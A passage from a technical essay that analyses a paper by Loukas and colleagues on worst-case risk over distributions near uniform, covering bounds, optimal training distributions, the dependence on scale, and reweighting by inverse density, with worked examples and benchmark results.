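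| Entropy gap $\gamma$ | Exact DD risk | Logarithmic bound | Additive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.15 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.80 | above 1 |
| 4.7 | 1 | above 1 | above 1 |

The additive bound is tighter than the logarithmic bound only for very small gaps. The logarithmic bound is close to the true value at moderate gaps but does not shrink to $r$ as $\gamma$ goes to zero.

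The paper's full theorem allows a tangent at any point $\alpha$ between $r$ and 1:

$$r_{\text{dd}}(f;\gamma) \;\leq\; \frac{\gamma - \log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-r}}{\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)}.$$

Below the threshold, the best choice of $\alpha$ is the DD risk itself, and the bound is then exact, because a tangent touches the curve at that point. A user can find this value by using each bound as the next $\alpha$. For $r = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 1$, starting from 1/2 gives 0.366 and then 0.357, which is correct to three decimal places. This is Newton's method for solving the equation, so the looser bounds aren't needed to calculate DD risk, but they are useful for seeing how it depends on $r$ and $\gamma$.

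### Small uniform risk, large DD risk

Because of the logarithm in the bound, DD risk falls very slowly as the classifier improves. At $\gamma = 1$, reducing DD risk from 0.36 to 0.1 requires cutting the uniform risk from 0.01 to about 0.0000018. Reducing it to 0.01 requires a uniform risk of about $10^{-46}$.

Even so, a finite sample can reduce DD risk towards zero in a problem where it cannot reduce worst-case risk at all. In the earlier problem of locating a threshold, 1,000 uniform draws typically leave an uncertainty of about 0.002. The DD risk at $\gamma = 1$ is then at most about 0.25, and roughly a million draws would bring it to 0.1.

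A user who finds $\gamma$ hard to choose can start from a tolerated error rate $s$ instead. The error rate stays at or below $s$ for every distribution with an entropy gap of at most $\text{kl}(s\,\|\,r)$. If the uniform error rate $r$ is 1% and the tolerated rate is 10%, that gap is about 0.14 nats, the same as for a distribution spread evenly over 87% of the domain. The test distribution therefore has little room to vary.

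The DD risk at $\gamma = 1$ is 0.36, even though the classifier's error region is a corner covering only 1% of the unit square. The risk is this high because entropy is an average over the whole distribution. A distribution can put 36% of its probability in the corner and still have an entropy gap of at most 1 if it spreads the rest over the other 99% of the square. Distributions that spread their probability more evenly have much lower error rates. If a test distribution covers 37% of the square evenly, the corner makes up at most 2.7% of the covered area, so the error rate is at most 0.027, about one-thirteenth of the DD risk. The same limit applies to every distribution whose density never exceeds $e$ times the uniform density, and all of these also have an entropy gap of at most 1.

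The entropy condition rules out distributions that consist entirely of adversarial inputs, but not distributions in which a third of the inputs are adversarial. This weakens the claim that the condition singles out natural variety. A clinic could exist where 36% of patients have a combination of test results that fills 1% of the domain, perhaps because it specialises in one disease. But the worst distribution puts the extra probability exactly where the model is wrong, and there is no particular reason to expect a natural distribution to do that. If the user assumes a cap on the density, CVaR computed under the uniform distribution gives a much smaller bound.

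### The ranking of classifiers stays the same

The theorem of Hu and colleagues on f-divergence balls also applies to a ball centred on $u$. DD risk therefore ranks classifiers with $r < e^{-\gamma}$ exactly as uniform risk does, and all classifiers with $r \geq e^{-\gamma}$ tie at 1. This result is less damaging than it is for a ball around $p$, because the learner gets the best classifier under $u$, which may well differ from the best one under $p$. Someone who can already measure uniform risk gains a guaranteed upper bound on the error rate under every distribution in the family, but no new way to choose between classifiers.

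The ranking of classifiers does not depend on $\gamma$, so a user can choose a classifier without settling on a value for $\gamma$, as long as the value they would have chosen keeps the best classifier below the threshold. The size of the guarantee still depends on $\gamma$.

The equivalence can fail when losses take more than two values. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.15 on every input, while another has a loss of 1 on a tenth of the domain and 0 elsewhere. The second model has the lower uniform risk, 0.10 compared with 0.15, but at $\gamma = 1$ its DD risk is 0.69, while the first model's is still 0.15. For regression, DD risk can therefore favour a different model than uniform risk does, because it penalises a model for concentrating its losses in one region.

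### Is DD risk always larger than expected risk?

By definition, the DD risk is at least as large as the expected risk under any distribution in the family, including $u$. Loukas and colleagues write that it is "always larger than the expected risk", but the two can be equal, for instance when the loss is the same everywhere.

The statement can fail for distributions outside the family. For example, a distribution spread evenly over the corner of the unit square has an entropy gap of 4.6 nats. The expected risk under it is 1, but the DD risk at $\gamma = 1$ is 0.36.

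The exception matters if the training distribution is concentrated. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are spread evenly over a tenth of the domain, and the rest evenly over the other nine tenths. The training distribution $p$ then has an entropy gap of about 1.8 nats. With $\gamma = 1$ the family excludes it, so the DD risk does not bound the error rate at the hospital that supplied the data. The user should either choose $\gamma$ to be at least $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,u)$ or check the expected risk under $p$ separately, which is easy because a validation set from $p$ is usually available.

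### What the minimax theorem adds

The paper also claims that the gap between DD risk and expected risk "can be zero when considering the optimal learner". This refers to a theorem in an appendix. For a loss that is convex in the model's prediction, and a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ that is compact and convex,

$$\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_\gamma}\, \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\; r_{\text{exp}}(f;q) \;=\; \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\; r_{\text{dd}}(f;\gamma).$$

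On the left, someone picks the best model after learning the test distribution, while on the right they have to pick a model before learning it. By the theorem, the worst-case risk is the same either way.

For example, let the target be 0 on the left half of the unit square and 1 on the right half, and let the models be constants $c$ between 0 and 1, with squared error as the loss. If a known share $q_R$ of the inputs falls on the right, the best constant is $q_R$, with an expected loss of $q_R(1-q_R)$. This is largest at $q_R = 1/2$, where it equals 1/4. Someone who does not know $q_R$ can pick $c = 1/2$, which has a loss of 1/4 everywhere. Its DD risk is therefore 1/4 for every $\gamma$, the same as the largest expected loss when $q_R$ is known.

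With zero-one loss and only two models, "always 0" and "always 1", the two values differ. Someone who knows $q_R$ can always keep the error rate to 1/2 or less, but someone who must choose a model before $q_R$ is known faces a worst-case error rate of 0.72 at $\gamma = 0.1$, and of 1 once $\gamma$ reaches $\log 2$. The theorem does not apply because zero-one loss is not convex in the prediction and neither is a set of two models convex. Tossing a coin for each prediction would restore equality, just as randomisation was needed in multi-distribution learning.

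The theorem has limited practical use because it compares only optimal values. It doesn't show that any particular model's DD risk is close to its expected risk under $p$ or $u$, or address learning from a finite sample. If the class contains the target function, both sides are zero and the statement is trivial. Loukas and colleagues call the result somewhat abstract and include it mainly for completeness.

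The proof contains a slip that does not affect the conclusion. To show that the limit of a sequence of distributions in the family is also in the family, the proof needs entropy to be upper semicontinuous, meaning that it cannot suddenly fall in the limit. Entropy has this property, and the inequality in the paper's next step is correct. But the paper mistakenly calls entropy lower semicontinuous, which would mean that it cannot suddenly rise in the limit. A counterexample is a sequence of distributions that evenly cover every other stripe of the unit square, with the stripes getting ever thinner. Each distribution has a gap of $\log 2$, but they converge to the uniform distribution, whose gap is 0.

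### The cost of dimension

Entropy gaps add up across independent coordinates. Suppose an input has 100 independent measurements, each with a gap of 0.1 nats. Each measurement is close to uniform, since its gap is slightly less than that of a measurement confined to nine tenths of its range. But the input's total gap is 10 nats, so keeping the DD risk below 1 requires a uniform risk below $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045. Keeping the DD risk below one half requires a uniform risk of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$.

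In a 100-dimensional cube, inputs whose coordinates each avoid a tenth of their range occupy $0.9^{100}$ of the volume, or about 0.003%. A model can be wrong on that whole region and still have a tiny error rate under the uniform distribution.

Dependence between coordinates widens the gap further. If two measurements are each uniform but always fall in the same tenth of their ranges, the pair has a gap of $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, all of it due to dependence. Fifty such pairs have a gap of 115 nats, and $e^{-115}$ is about $10^{-50}$. Test results, pixels and words are all strongly dependent, so the entropy gap of realistic inputs in a box-shaped domain is probably very large.

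Loukas and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis points towards a curse of dimensionality unless the test distribution is diverse enough, and that one cannot expect robustness to every diverse distribution unless $\gamma$ stays bounded as the dimension grows. This condition is demanding because a bounded gap leaves little room for each coordinate to shift in high dimensions. If 100 independent coordinates share a total gap of 1 nat equally, each can have at most about 57% of its probability in one half of its range, compared with 50% under an even split.

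Restricting the domain to realistic combinations of measurements makes the uniform distribution on it closer to real data, which shrinks the gap. But the user then needs to know which combinations are realistic, which is much harder than knowing the range of each measurement.

### A test on Gaussian mixtures

Loukas and colleagues tested the bound on 35 random tasks in the unit square, where they could control the whole setup. For each task, they placed four bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions at random, two for each class, and labelled every point with the class that was more likely there. They trained a small neural network on between 100 and 10,000 uniformly drawn examples.

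To approximate the worst test distribution, they drew 10,000 points uniformly and started with all the ones the network got wrong. They then added points one at a time, always choosing the one that raised the entropy most, to build a test set that satisfied the entropy condition. The share of errors in this set is their estimate of the DD risk. Since the entropy estimators they tried were biased, they divided the square into $100 \times 100$ bins and computed the entropy from the share of points in each.

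The estimated DD risk fell as the training set grew, and it fell faster for smaller entropy gaps. The number of examples needed for a low DD risk rose sharply with $\gamma$. At every setting, the estimate stayed below the theoretical bound, and the bound was low enough to be informative. Loukas and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two to the greedy construction, which reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the optimum when maximising entropy. This guarantee does not directly limit the error in the estimated risk.

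The estimate should fall below the bound, because it is a theorem that every test distribution in the family has an expected risk no higher than the DD risk. Only an error in estimating the entropy or the risk could have put the result above the bound. The experiment is therefore more informative about how the risk falls with sample size than about whether the bound is true.

The binned entropy is also biased downward. If 10,000 points are drawn uniformly at random and sorted into 10,000 bins, about 3,700 bins stay empty, and the estimated entropy is about 0.57 nats below its true value. Unless the target allows for this bias, the procedure keeps adding correctly classified points after the set is diverse enough, and so underestimates the DD risk.

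The greedy search was not necessary, because under zero-one loss the exact DD risk depends only on $r$ and $\gamma$. The same 10,000 uniform points would give a direct estimate of $r$. If the true $r$ is 0.01, the standard error of that estimate would be 0.001, and the DD risk at $\gamma = 1$ would be 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.01. In real problems, the difficulty is getting labelled points from the uniform distribution at all, which is not a problem on a two-dimensional square.

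## Is the uniform distribution the best one to train on?

Some learners can choose where their training examples come from, as a drug company does when it decides which compounds to test. Loukas and colleagues prove that sampling uniformly from the domain gives such a learner the lowest guaranteed DD risk, assuming it knows nothing about the target function. A learner that knows something about the function can often do better with another distribution. What counts as uniform also depends on the scale chosen for the inputs.

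### The theorem and its proof

Let $\mathcal{F}_{p,\varepsilon}$ be the set of all classifiers whose expected risk under $p$ is exactly $\varepsilon$. Under zero-one loss, for every training distribution $p$ other than $u$,

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{u,\varepsilon}} r_{\text{dd}}(f;\gamma) \;\leq\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{p,\varepsilon}} r_{\text{dd}}(f;\gamma).$$

Each side describes a learner that has reached an error rate of $\varepsilon$ under its own training distribution. The maximum is over every classifier the learner might have produced, since an error rate does not determine where the errors are.

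The DD risk depends only on the share of the domain's volume that the error region fills, and a larger share never lowers it. If the learner trains on $u$, that share is $\varepsilon$ whichever classifier it picks. If it trains on a non-uniform $p$, the share can be larger. For example, a classifier could be wrong on exactly the inputs where $p$ has the lowest density, added in increasing order of density until their total probability under $p$ is $\varepsilon$. Because $p$ is sparser than average there, this region fills more than $\varepsilon$ of the volume, so the classifier's DD risk is at least as high as that of any classifier in $\mathcal{F}_{u,\varepsilon}$.

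On the unit square with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this region is the familiar corner. A learner that reaches this error rate under $p$ might therefore have a DD risk of 0.36 at $\gamma = 1$. If it reaches the same error rate under $u$, its DD risk is 0.22.

The paper assumes $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2 so that the DD risk grows with the error region. This assumption is unnecessary, because the worst test distribution always assigns the error region a probability at least as large as its share of the volume.

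Loukas and colleagues find it appealing that the best training distribution is the same for every $\gamma$, since $\gamma$ is hard to choose. But the same proof works for a KL ball around any other distribution. If the ball is centred on the distribution of the hospital's own patients, that distribution is the best one to train on. The uniform distribution is best here because the definition of DD risk centres the ball on it.

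### What the theorem assumes about learning

The theorem depends on training only through the error rate $\varepsilon$. It therefore describes what a known error rate guarantees, and it would apply just as well to choosing a distribution for testing.

It also assumes that the learner can reach the same $\varepsilon$ under any distribution. In the previous section's hospital example, 90% of patients came from a tenth of the domain. A 1% error rate on those patients could mean errors on 9% of the domain's volume. To match the guarantee from a 1% error rate under $u$, the learner needs an error rate of about 0.11% on the hospital's patients. The learner may be able to reach that rate, because a hospital has plenty of data on its own patients but would struggle to find people with every possible combination of test results.

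Loukas and colleagues state three further limits of the theorem. It does not account for inductive bias, which can come from the data representation, the type of model or the optimisation method. It also does not account for the gap between empirical and expected risk. Finally, it is less relevant when information about the test distribution is available, such as unlabelled test inputs.

The best training distribution depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. In the earlier problem of locating a threshold between 0 and 1, suppose the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the learner considers only thresholds in that range. With 1,000 draws from between 0.4 and 0.6, the gap around the threshold is typically about 0.0004, compared with 0.002 for draws from the whole interval. The error region is therefore a fifth as large, and the DD risk is lower. The theorem still holds because $\mathcal{F}_{p,\varepsilon}$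 includes classifiers that are wrong below 0.4 or above 0.6, but this learner would never choose one of them.

### Fitting a straight line

A clearer case comes from regression. Suppose that the target is a straight line on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, and that each label has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The learner fits a line to $n$ examples by least squares. González (2015), in *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning*, uses the general formula for the variance of such a prediction,

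$$\sigma^2\, \phi(x)^\top (Z^\top Z)^{-1} \phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the terms in the model, here $1$ and $x$, and $Z$ has one row of these terms for each training input. If the training inputs average zero and their squares average $m$, the variance at $x$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{x^2}{m}\right).$$

Placing half of the inputs at each end of the interval gives $m = 1$, while spreading them evenly gives $m = 1/3$ for large $n$. The table shows the variance in units of $\sigma^2/n$.

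| Training inputs | At the centre | At the ends | Average over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Uniform | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Uniform sampling needs twice as many examples as sampling at the ends to achieve the same maximum variance, because points far apart determine a slope more precisely than points close together. Sampling at the ends gives lower variance at every input except 0, where the two are equal. It therefore gives a lower average squared error under every test distribution not concentrated entirely at 0, including the uniform one.

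The assumption of equal expected risk holds exactly in this example. Averaged over the learner's own training distribution, the variance is $2\sigma^2/n$ in both cases. Uniform training loses because the learner knows that the target is a line. (The theorem is about zero-one loss, so the example does not contradict it.)

### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published the general result behind this example in 1960. Let the model have $k$ coefficients, and define

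$$M(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top\big], \qquad d(x) = \phi(x)^\top M(p)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

The variance at $x$ is then $\sigma^2 d(x)/n$. The average of $d(x)$ over $p$ is the trace of $M(p)^{-1}M(p)$, the $k \times k$ identity matrix, so it equals $k$. The maximum of $d(x)$ is therefore at least $k$ for every training distribution.

By the theorem, the maximum of $d(x)$ is exactly $k$ if and only if $p$ maximizes the determinant of $M(p)$, which measures how precisely the data determine all the coefficients together. If some input had $d(x) > k$, moving a little probability to it would increase the logarithm of the determinant at a rate of $d(x) - k$. No such input can exist when the determinant is already at its maximum.

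For a straight line, the determinant is the variance of the training inputs, which is largest when half of them are at each end. For a quadratic, the best distribution puts a third of the inputs at each of $-1$, 0 and 1, and the maximum of $d(x)$ is then 3, compared with 9 under uniform sampling. In general, for a polynomial with $k$ coefficients, the maximum is $k^2$ under uniform sampling and $k$ under the best distribution, so with ten coefficients a learner trained on uniform samples needs ten times as much data.

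Uniform sampling is optimal for some other models. If the model is a sum of sine and cosine waves that each complete a whole number of cycles over the interval, $d(x)$ equals $k$ everywhere under the uniform distribution. A repeating pattern has no ends, so no input is more useful than another.

Training only at the ends is risky if the target contains a small quadratic term $cx^2$ that the learner's model leaves out. This term equals $c$ at both ends, so the fitted line is too high by $c$ at the centre, and more data from the ends will not correct this error. With evenly spaced inputs, the largest error from the omitted term is $2c/3$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$, uniform training has the lower maximum mean squared error once $c$ exceeds about 0.07, and this threshold falls as the sample grows. This gives some support to the theorem of Loukas and colleagues, at least for a learner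 whose model may be wrong.

### Training and test distributions that differ

Training on the uniform distribution is not always best, even at an entropy gap of zero, where the uniform distribution is the only test distribution. The straight line is a counterexample, and González and Abu-Mostafa (2015) showed in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* that such cases are not rare.

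In simulations described in his thesis, González used 31 distributions on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, consisting of the uniform one and ten each of three other shapes. For each pair of training and test distributions, he generated 1,000 random classification problems with 100 data sets each. In 14% of the pairs, the mismatched training distribution did better than the matched one in more than half of the runs. In a regression version, the share was 30% with 100 training examples, 21% with 500, and 20% with 3,000.

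He calls the best training distribution for a given test distribution its dual distribution. It is best on average over many target functions, so finding it does not require knowing the target. In regression with 100 examples, training on the dual reduced the error by 46% for a steep exponential test distribution and by 21% for a narrow normal one. Both test distributions put most of their probability in a small part of the interval, where the terms of the model hardly vary. This makes the coefficients difficult to estimate, so a wider spread of training inputs probably helps for the same reason it does with a straight line.

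When the test distribution was uniform, training on the dual distribution reduced the error by only 0.5%. González's model was made of sine and cosine waves, for which the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem also supports uniform training. The gain could have been much larger with a polynomial model.

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit for mixtures of several sources. To see how this can arise, suppose that 90% of test inputs come from group A and 10% from group B, that nothing learned about one group helps with the other, and that the error in each group is 1 divided by its number of training examples. With $n$ examples in the same 90:10 proportions, the average error is $2/n$. With 75% from A and 25% from B, it is $1.6/n$, because the extra examples help B more than their loss hurts A. This split is the best one here, and it is closer to equal than the test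 proportions. But if the groups are equally common in testing and A needs nine times as many examples as B to reach the same error, the best split is 75:25 rather than equal.

### Choosing images for a small training set

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan studied the question with real images in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021). Kernel regression predicts an output from the similarity between the new input and each training input, and very wide neural networks behave like it under certain conditions. Canatar and colleagues derived a formula for its average error when the training and test distributions differ. This error can be higher or lower than when the two distributions match.

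They applied the formula to the task of telling handwritten 8s from 9s. The test distribution gave every image the same probability. They then adjusted the training probability of each image to minimise the predicted error for a training sample of 30 images. The resulting distribution gave a lower error than uniform sampling, and experiments agreed with the formula. The images with the highest training probability were typical examples, close to the centre of their class.

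A training distribution that was best for a small sample could do worse than others for a larger one, and the best distributions became flatter as the sample grew. Another example suggests why. The inputs have 120 coordinates, and the target depends strongly on 40 of them and weakly on another 20. With fewer than 60 training examples, it is better to vary only the 40 important coordinates and keep the others at zero. But the learner then cannot learn the weak effects, so some error remains however much data it collects. With more than 60 training examples, it is therefore better to vary all 60 coordinates that affect the target.

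Canatar and colleagues note that optimising the training distribution requires knowing the exact test distribution, that their derivation uses a physics method that is not fully rigorous, and that their results apply to neural networks only where these behave like kernel regression. The optimisation also used the correct label of every image in the collection. It therefore shows that a better distribution than the uniform one exists, but someone who had all those labels would not need to train on only 30 images.

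### A result that relies on cryptography

Mismatched training data can outperform matched data even when the learner uses the best efficient method for each, where "efficient" means that running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Pérez-Guijarro (2025) shows this in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*. The studies above fix the learning method, so they leave open the possibility that mismatch only compensates for a poor one. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

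In the construction, an input is a string of $n$ bits and the test distribution is uniform over all $2^n$ strings. The target depends on an $n$-bit secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the target quickly, but its outputs look random to an efficient learner without the key. At $n$ exceptional inputs, the target returns the bits of the key, one per input.

Let $n = 100$. A learner that trains on the exceptional inputs, each with equal probability, needs about 520 draws on average to see them all. It then knows the key and can compute the target everywhere, so its worst-case risk is zero. A learner that trains on uniform strings has a chance of about $10^{-28}$ per draw of seeing an exceptional input. As $n$ grows, no efficient learner trained on uniform strings does noticeably better than guessing.

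The uniform sample contains enough information. By a standard bound, about 7,200 uniform examples are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, every one of the $2^{100}$ possible keys with an error rate above 1%. But finding a key that fits the examples could mean trying most of the possibilities. Pérez-Guijarro notes that the obstacle disappears without the limit on computing time. He acknowledges that the example relies on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural problems have this property. Textbooks and worked examples might be a loose analogy, since they teach a rule much faster than a random sample of its applications does.

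### Uniform over what?

The theorem also depends on how one measures volume. Suppose the inputs are squares with sides between 0 and 1 metre. If side length is uniformly distributed, half of the squares have an area below 0.25 square metres. If area is uniformly distributed, only a quarter do. Someone who follows the theorem will therefore collect different training sets depending on whether they record sides or areas, even though the squares, their correct labels and the possible classifiers are the same. On the area scale, the distribution with uniform side length has an entropy gap of 0.31 nats.

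The previous section showed that a change of scale can alter a classifier's DD risk. It can also alter the advice on what data to collect, without limit. Any distribution of a single measurement with positive density throughout its range becomes uniform if one replaces each value with its percentile. A hospital's own patients are uniformly distributed on such a scale. For several measurements, one can take the percentile of the second among patients with the same value of the first, and so on. KL divergence does not depend on the scale, so a ball around $u$ in the new coordinates is a ball around $p$ in the old ones. Choosing between DD risk and an ordinary KL ball around the training data therefore means choosing coordinates, and the theorem gives no basis for that choice.

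Sometimes there is a natural choice of scale. If users can set a machine's dial anywhere from 0 to 10, the dial's position is a reasonable scale. It is harder to say whether a hospital should treat a rise in concentration from 1 to 2 as equal to a rise from 50 to 51 or to one from 50 to 100.

The uniform distribution also depends on where the domain ends. If a cautious user doubles the range of each of ten measurements, the original domain makes up 1/1,024 of the new one. Only about ten of 10,000 training examples drawn uniformly from the new domain would fall in the original one.

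### Images and text

The problem is much worse with raw images. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers. Drawing each one uniformly between black and white produces static, and no realistic number of draws would produce a handwritten digit. The pictures of static would also look alike to a person. Their average brightness lies between 0.48 and 0.52 about 95% of the time, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas ordinary photographs range from very dark to very bright.

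Uniform sampling has the same problem with text. Only about 13,000 of the 11.9 million five-letter strings are English words. The chance that ten strings drawn at random are all words, whether or not they form a sentence, is about $2 \times 10^{-30}$.

Such inputs have no correct label, since static is neither an 8 nor a 9, so the domain has to leave them out. The "set of all natural objects" that Loukas and colleagues suggest excludes static, but defining a uniform distribution over it also requires a way to compare the volumes of its parts. For instance, it is unclear whether photographs of cats should have the same total volume as photographs of beetles, or whether each species of beetle should count separately. Counting the photographs that people have taken would determine the volumes, but would bring back the uneven distribution that uniform training is supposed to correct.

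### Can a learned representation supply the scale?

A more practical option is to define the domain in a learned representation. A neural network pretrained on a large collection converts each image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tends to place similar inputs close together. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes most of its pixel values but should hardly move its embedding. Volume in this space is therefore more likely to reflect differences that matter for the task. In their experiments on real data, Loukas and colleagues estimate the density of the training set from embeddings.

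But the scale then depends on the network. Two equally accurate networks can space the same inputs differently, so each can have its own uniform distribution. A network also tends to represent most finely the distinctions that were useful in its training, and it may squeeze unfamiliar inputs into a small region. Suppose that an error region has 1% of the volume on the original scale but only 0.01% in the embedding. At $\gamma = 1$, the DD risk drops from 0.36 to about 0.16, although the classifier makes the same mistakes. Uniform sampling in the embedding would also select these inputs a hundred times less often, and they may be the rare cases that a uniform training set was meant to cover.

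In the extreme case, the network gives the same embedding to two inputs with different correct outputs, and no distribution over embeddings can then distinguish them. An embedding space can also contain large regions that correspond to no real input, so the problem of static may recur and be harder to notice. Loukas and colleagues write that further work must determine which embeddings to use for each problem.

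## What can be done when the training data are not uniform?

Most learners have to work with the examples they can get. A hospital, for example, cannot recruit patients with every possible combination of test results, but it can give its unusual patients more weight in training or leave out some of the common ones. If it starts from a pretrained model, it can also limit how much training changes it. Loukas and colleagues analyse weighting, which they call rebalancing, and small changes to a pretrained model, which they call gentle finetuning.

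### Weighting by inverse density

Rebalancing starts from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{u(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim u}\big[\ell(x)\big],$$

which holds because $p(x)$ cancels in the integral. A weighted average over training examples therefore estimates the uniform risk. Shimodaira's correction for covariate shift uses the same idea, but its weights require a known test distribution. Loukas and colleagues always weight towards the uniform distribution, relying on their theorem that it is the best one to train on. Since the density of $u$ is constant, the weights only have to be proportional to $1/p(x)$.

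In the hospital example, 90% of patients come from a tenth of the domain. The density is 9 in that tenth and 1/9 elsewhere, so a rare patient gets 81 times the weight of a common one. This weighting balances the sample but makes estimates less precise than a uniform sample of the same size would. If the loss is unrelated to where a patient lies in the domain, a weighted average over 10,000 patients is about as precise as a plain average over 1,233 patients drawn uniformly.

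The hospital does not know $p(x)$ and has to estimate it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pass each training input through a pretrained network to get its embedding, and optionally compress the embedding to 8, 64 or 256 numbers.
2. Fit a probability density $\hat p$ to the embeddings.
3. Give each example a weight proportional to $\min\{1/\hat p(x)^{\tau},\, \beta\}$.
4. Train the classifier on the weighted loss.

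Loukas and colleagues estimate the density with a masked autoregressive flow. A single layer goes through the numbers in an embedding in order and gives each one a bell curve. A small neural network computes the curve's centre and width from the numbers that came before. Stacking ten layers produces distributions with much more complicated shapes. The researchers hold back a tenth of the data to decide when to stop fitting.

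Lowering the exponent $\tau$ makes the weights more even. With $\tau = 1/2$, the ratio of 81 in the hospital example becomes 9. The researchers kept $\tau$ at 1 in their experiments and set the cap $\beta$ at the 99% quantile to keep a few outliers from dominating training. This cap can remove the correction where it matters most. On the unit square, examples in the corner where the classifier fails should get about ten times the weight of the others. But they make up only 0.1% of the data, so the cap lowers their weight to that of the rest, which makes rebalancing the same as ordinary training.

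Another version of the method also uses the training examples' class labels. It fits the density of the inputs within each class, then gives extra weight to rare classes. If every input has one correct output, the joint density of an input and its label equals the density of the input alone, so conditioning on the label can change only how well the flow fits. But the extra weight for rare classes changes the target, so it is no longer the uniform distribution over inputs.

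### Evenness against sampling error

Loukas and colleagues bound the uniform risk of a model trained this way. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, that the model has Lipschitz constant at most $\mu$, and that the weights $w(x)$ lie between 0 and $\beta$ and have Lipschitz constant $L_w$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $n$ training examples,

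$$r_{\text{exp}}(f;u) \;\leq\; \hat r_w(f) + (\beta\lambda\mu + L_w)\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(p,\hat p_n)\big] + 2\beta\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \int_{\mathcal{X}} |u(x) - p(x)w(x)|\,dx.$$

The first term, $\hat r_w(f)$, is the weighted average loss on the training examples. The second is the expected Wasserstein distance between $p$ and the sample $\hat p_n$, multiplied by a limit on how fast the weighted loss can change between a training example and a nearby unseen input. The third accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. The last is the unevenness that remains after weighting.

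Weights of exactly $u(x)/p(x)$ make the last term zero, but they make $\beta$ large where data are sparse, which increases the second and third terms. The table gives the third and fourth terms for the hospital example with 10,000 patients and $\delta = 0.05$. It leaves out the Wasserstein term, which depends on how sharply the density changes between the two regions.

| Weights | Unlucky sample | Remaining unevenness |
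|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| Capped at 3 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Full, up to 9 | 0.44 | 0 |

Full weights have the smallest total here. With only 500 patients, capped weights do better, with a total of 1.3 compared with 2.0 for full weights, but neither total is a useful bound because the loss cannot exceed 1. The third term is four times as large as necessary. Changing one example changes the weighted average by at most $\beta/n$, so the standard inequality gives $\beta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which reduces the term from 0.44 to 0.11.

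The Wasserstein term is a bigger obstacle. If embeddings really varied in 256 independent directions, halving the term would take about $10^{77}$ times as many examples. Loukas and colleagues point out that it shrinks faster when $p$ is concentrated, as real embeddings usually are, but a concentrated $p$ also requires larger weights. The theorem assumes that the weights do not depend on the training set, but in the experiments the researchers fitted the flow to the training set. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding the trade-off than for certifying a model.

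If the aim is only to measure the uniform risk of a finished model, weighted validation examples are enough, and the Wasserstein term disappears. Using a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis, Loukas and colleagues show that the number of examples needed is roughly $e^{D_{\text{KL}}(u\|p)}$, with some margin. For the hospital this number is only about 6, so a few hundred patients should give a reasonable estimate. But the divergence adds up over independent measurements, so with twenty measurements, each as uneven as the hospital's distribution, the number is about $2\times10^{15}$.

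### No weight can replace missing data

If $p(x)$ is zero in some region, so is $p(x)w(x)$, whatever the weight. The remaining unevenness is then at least the region's share of the domain. For example, if $p$ is zero in the corner of the unit square, a model that is perfect everywhere else can still be wrong on the whole corner.

The same thing can happen with combinations of features, even when each feature is common on its own. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow and no other dog does, "husky" and "snow" fit the labels equally well. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call this a complete spurious correlation. Reweighting methods rely on labelled examples that break the correlation, such as a husky on grass, and these training data contain none.

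Daniels and colleagues use unlabelled inputs from the test distribution instead. They train several classifiers that all fit the labelled data, find the unlabelled inputs on which these classifiers already disagree most, and train the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those inputs. One classifier may learn to detect huskies and another to detect snow. A few labelled test examples are then enough to choose between them.

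The user has to set a lower bound on how often the two features indicate different labels in the test data. On six data sets, a bound of 0.1 gave the best results of any method when the features indicated different labels in 10% of test inputs, but accuracy fell as that share grew. A bound of 0.5 gave the best results at shares of 50% or more and did badly below that. Rebalancing needs no such information about the test distribution, but it can't resolve this kind of ambiguity.

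### Results on benchmarks

In a controlled test, Loukas and colleagues reused their classification tasks on the unit square but drew the training inputs from a bell curve centred in the middle. With 500 examples, the estimated DD risk fell as the bell curve widened towards uniform. Rebalancing lowered both the uniform risk and the DD risk, and the benefit was about the same at every sample size they tried, so more data from the middle of the square did not make up for the unevenness.

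The table shows their results on public benchmarks for ordinary training, the best version of rebalancing that computes weights from inputs alone, and the best version that also uses class labels. Choosing the best version makes rebalancing look slightly better than it is. The figures are percentages except for PovertyMap, and higher is always better.

| Data set and measure | Ordinary training | Inputs only | With labels |
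|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 | 33.5 | 35.5 |
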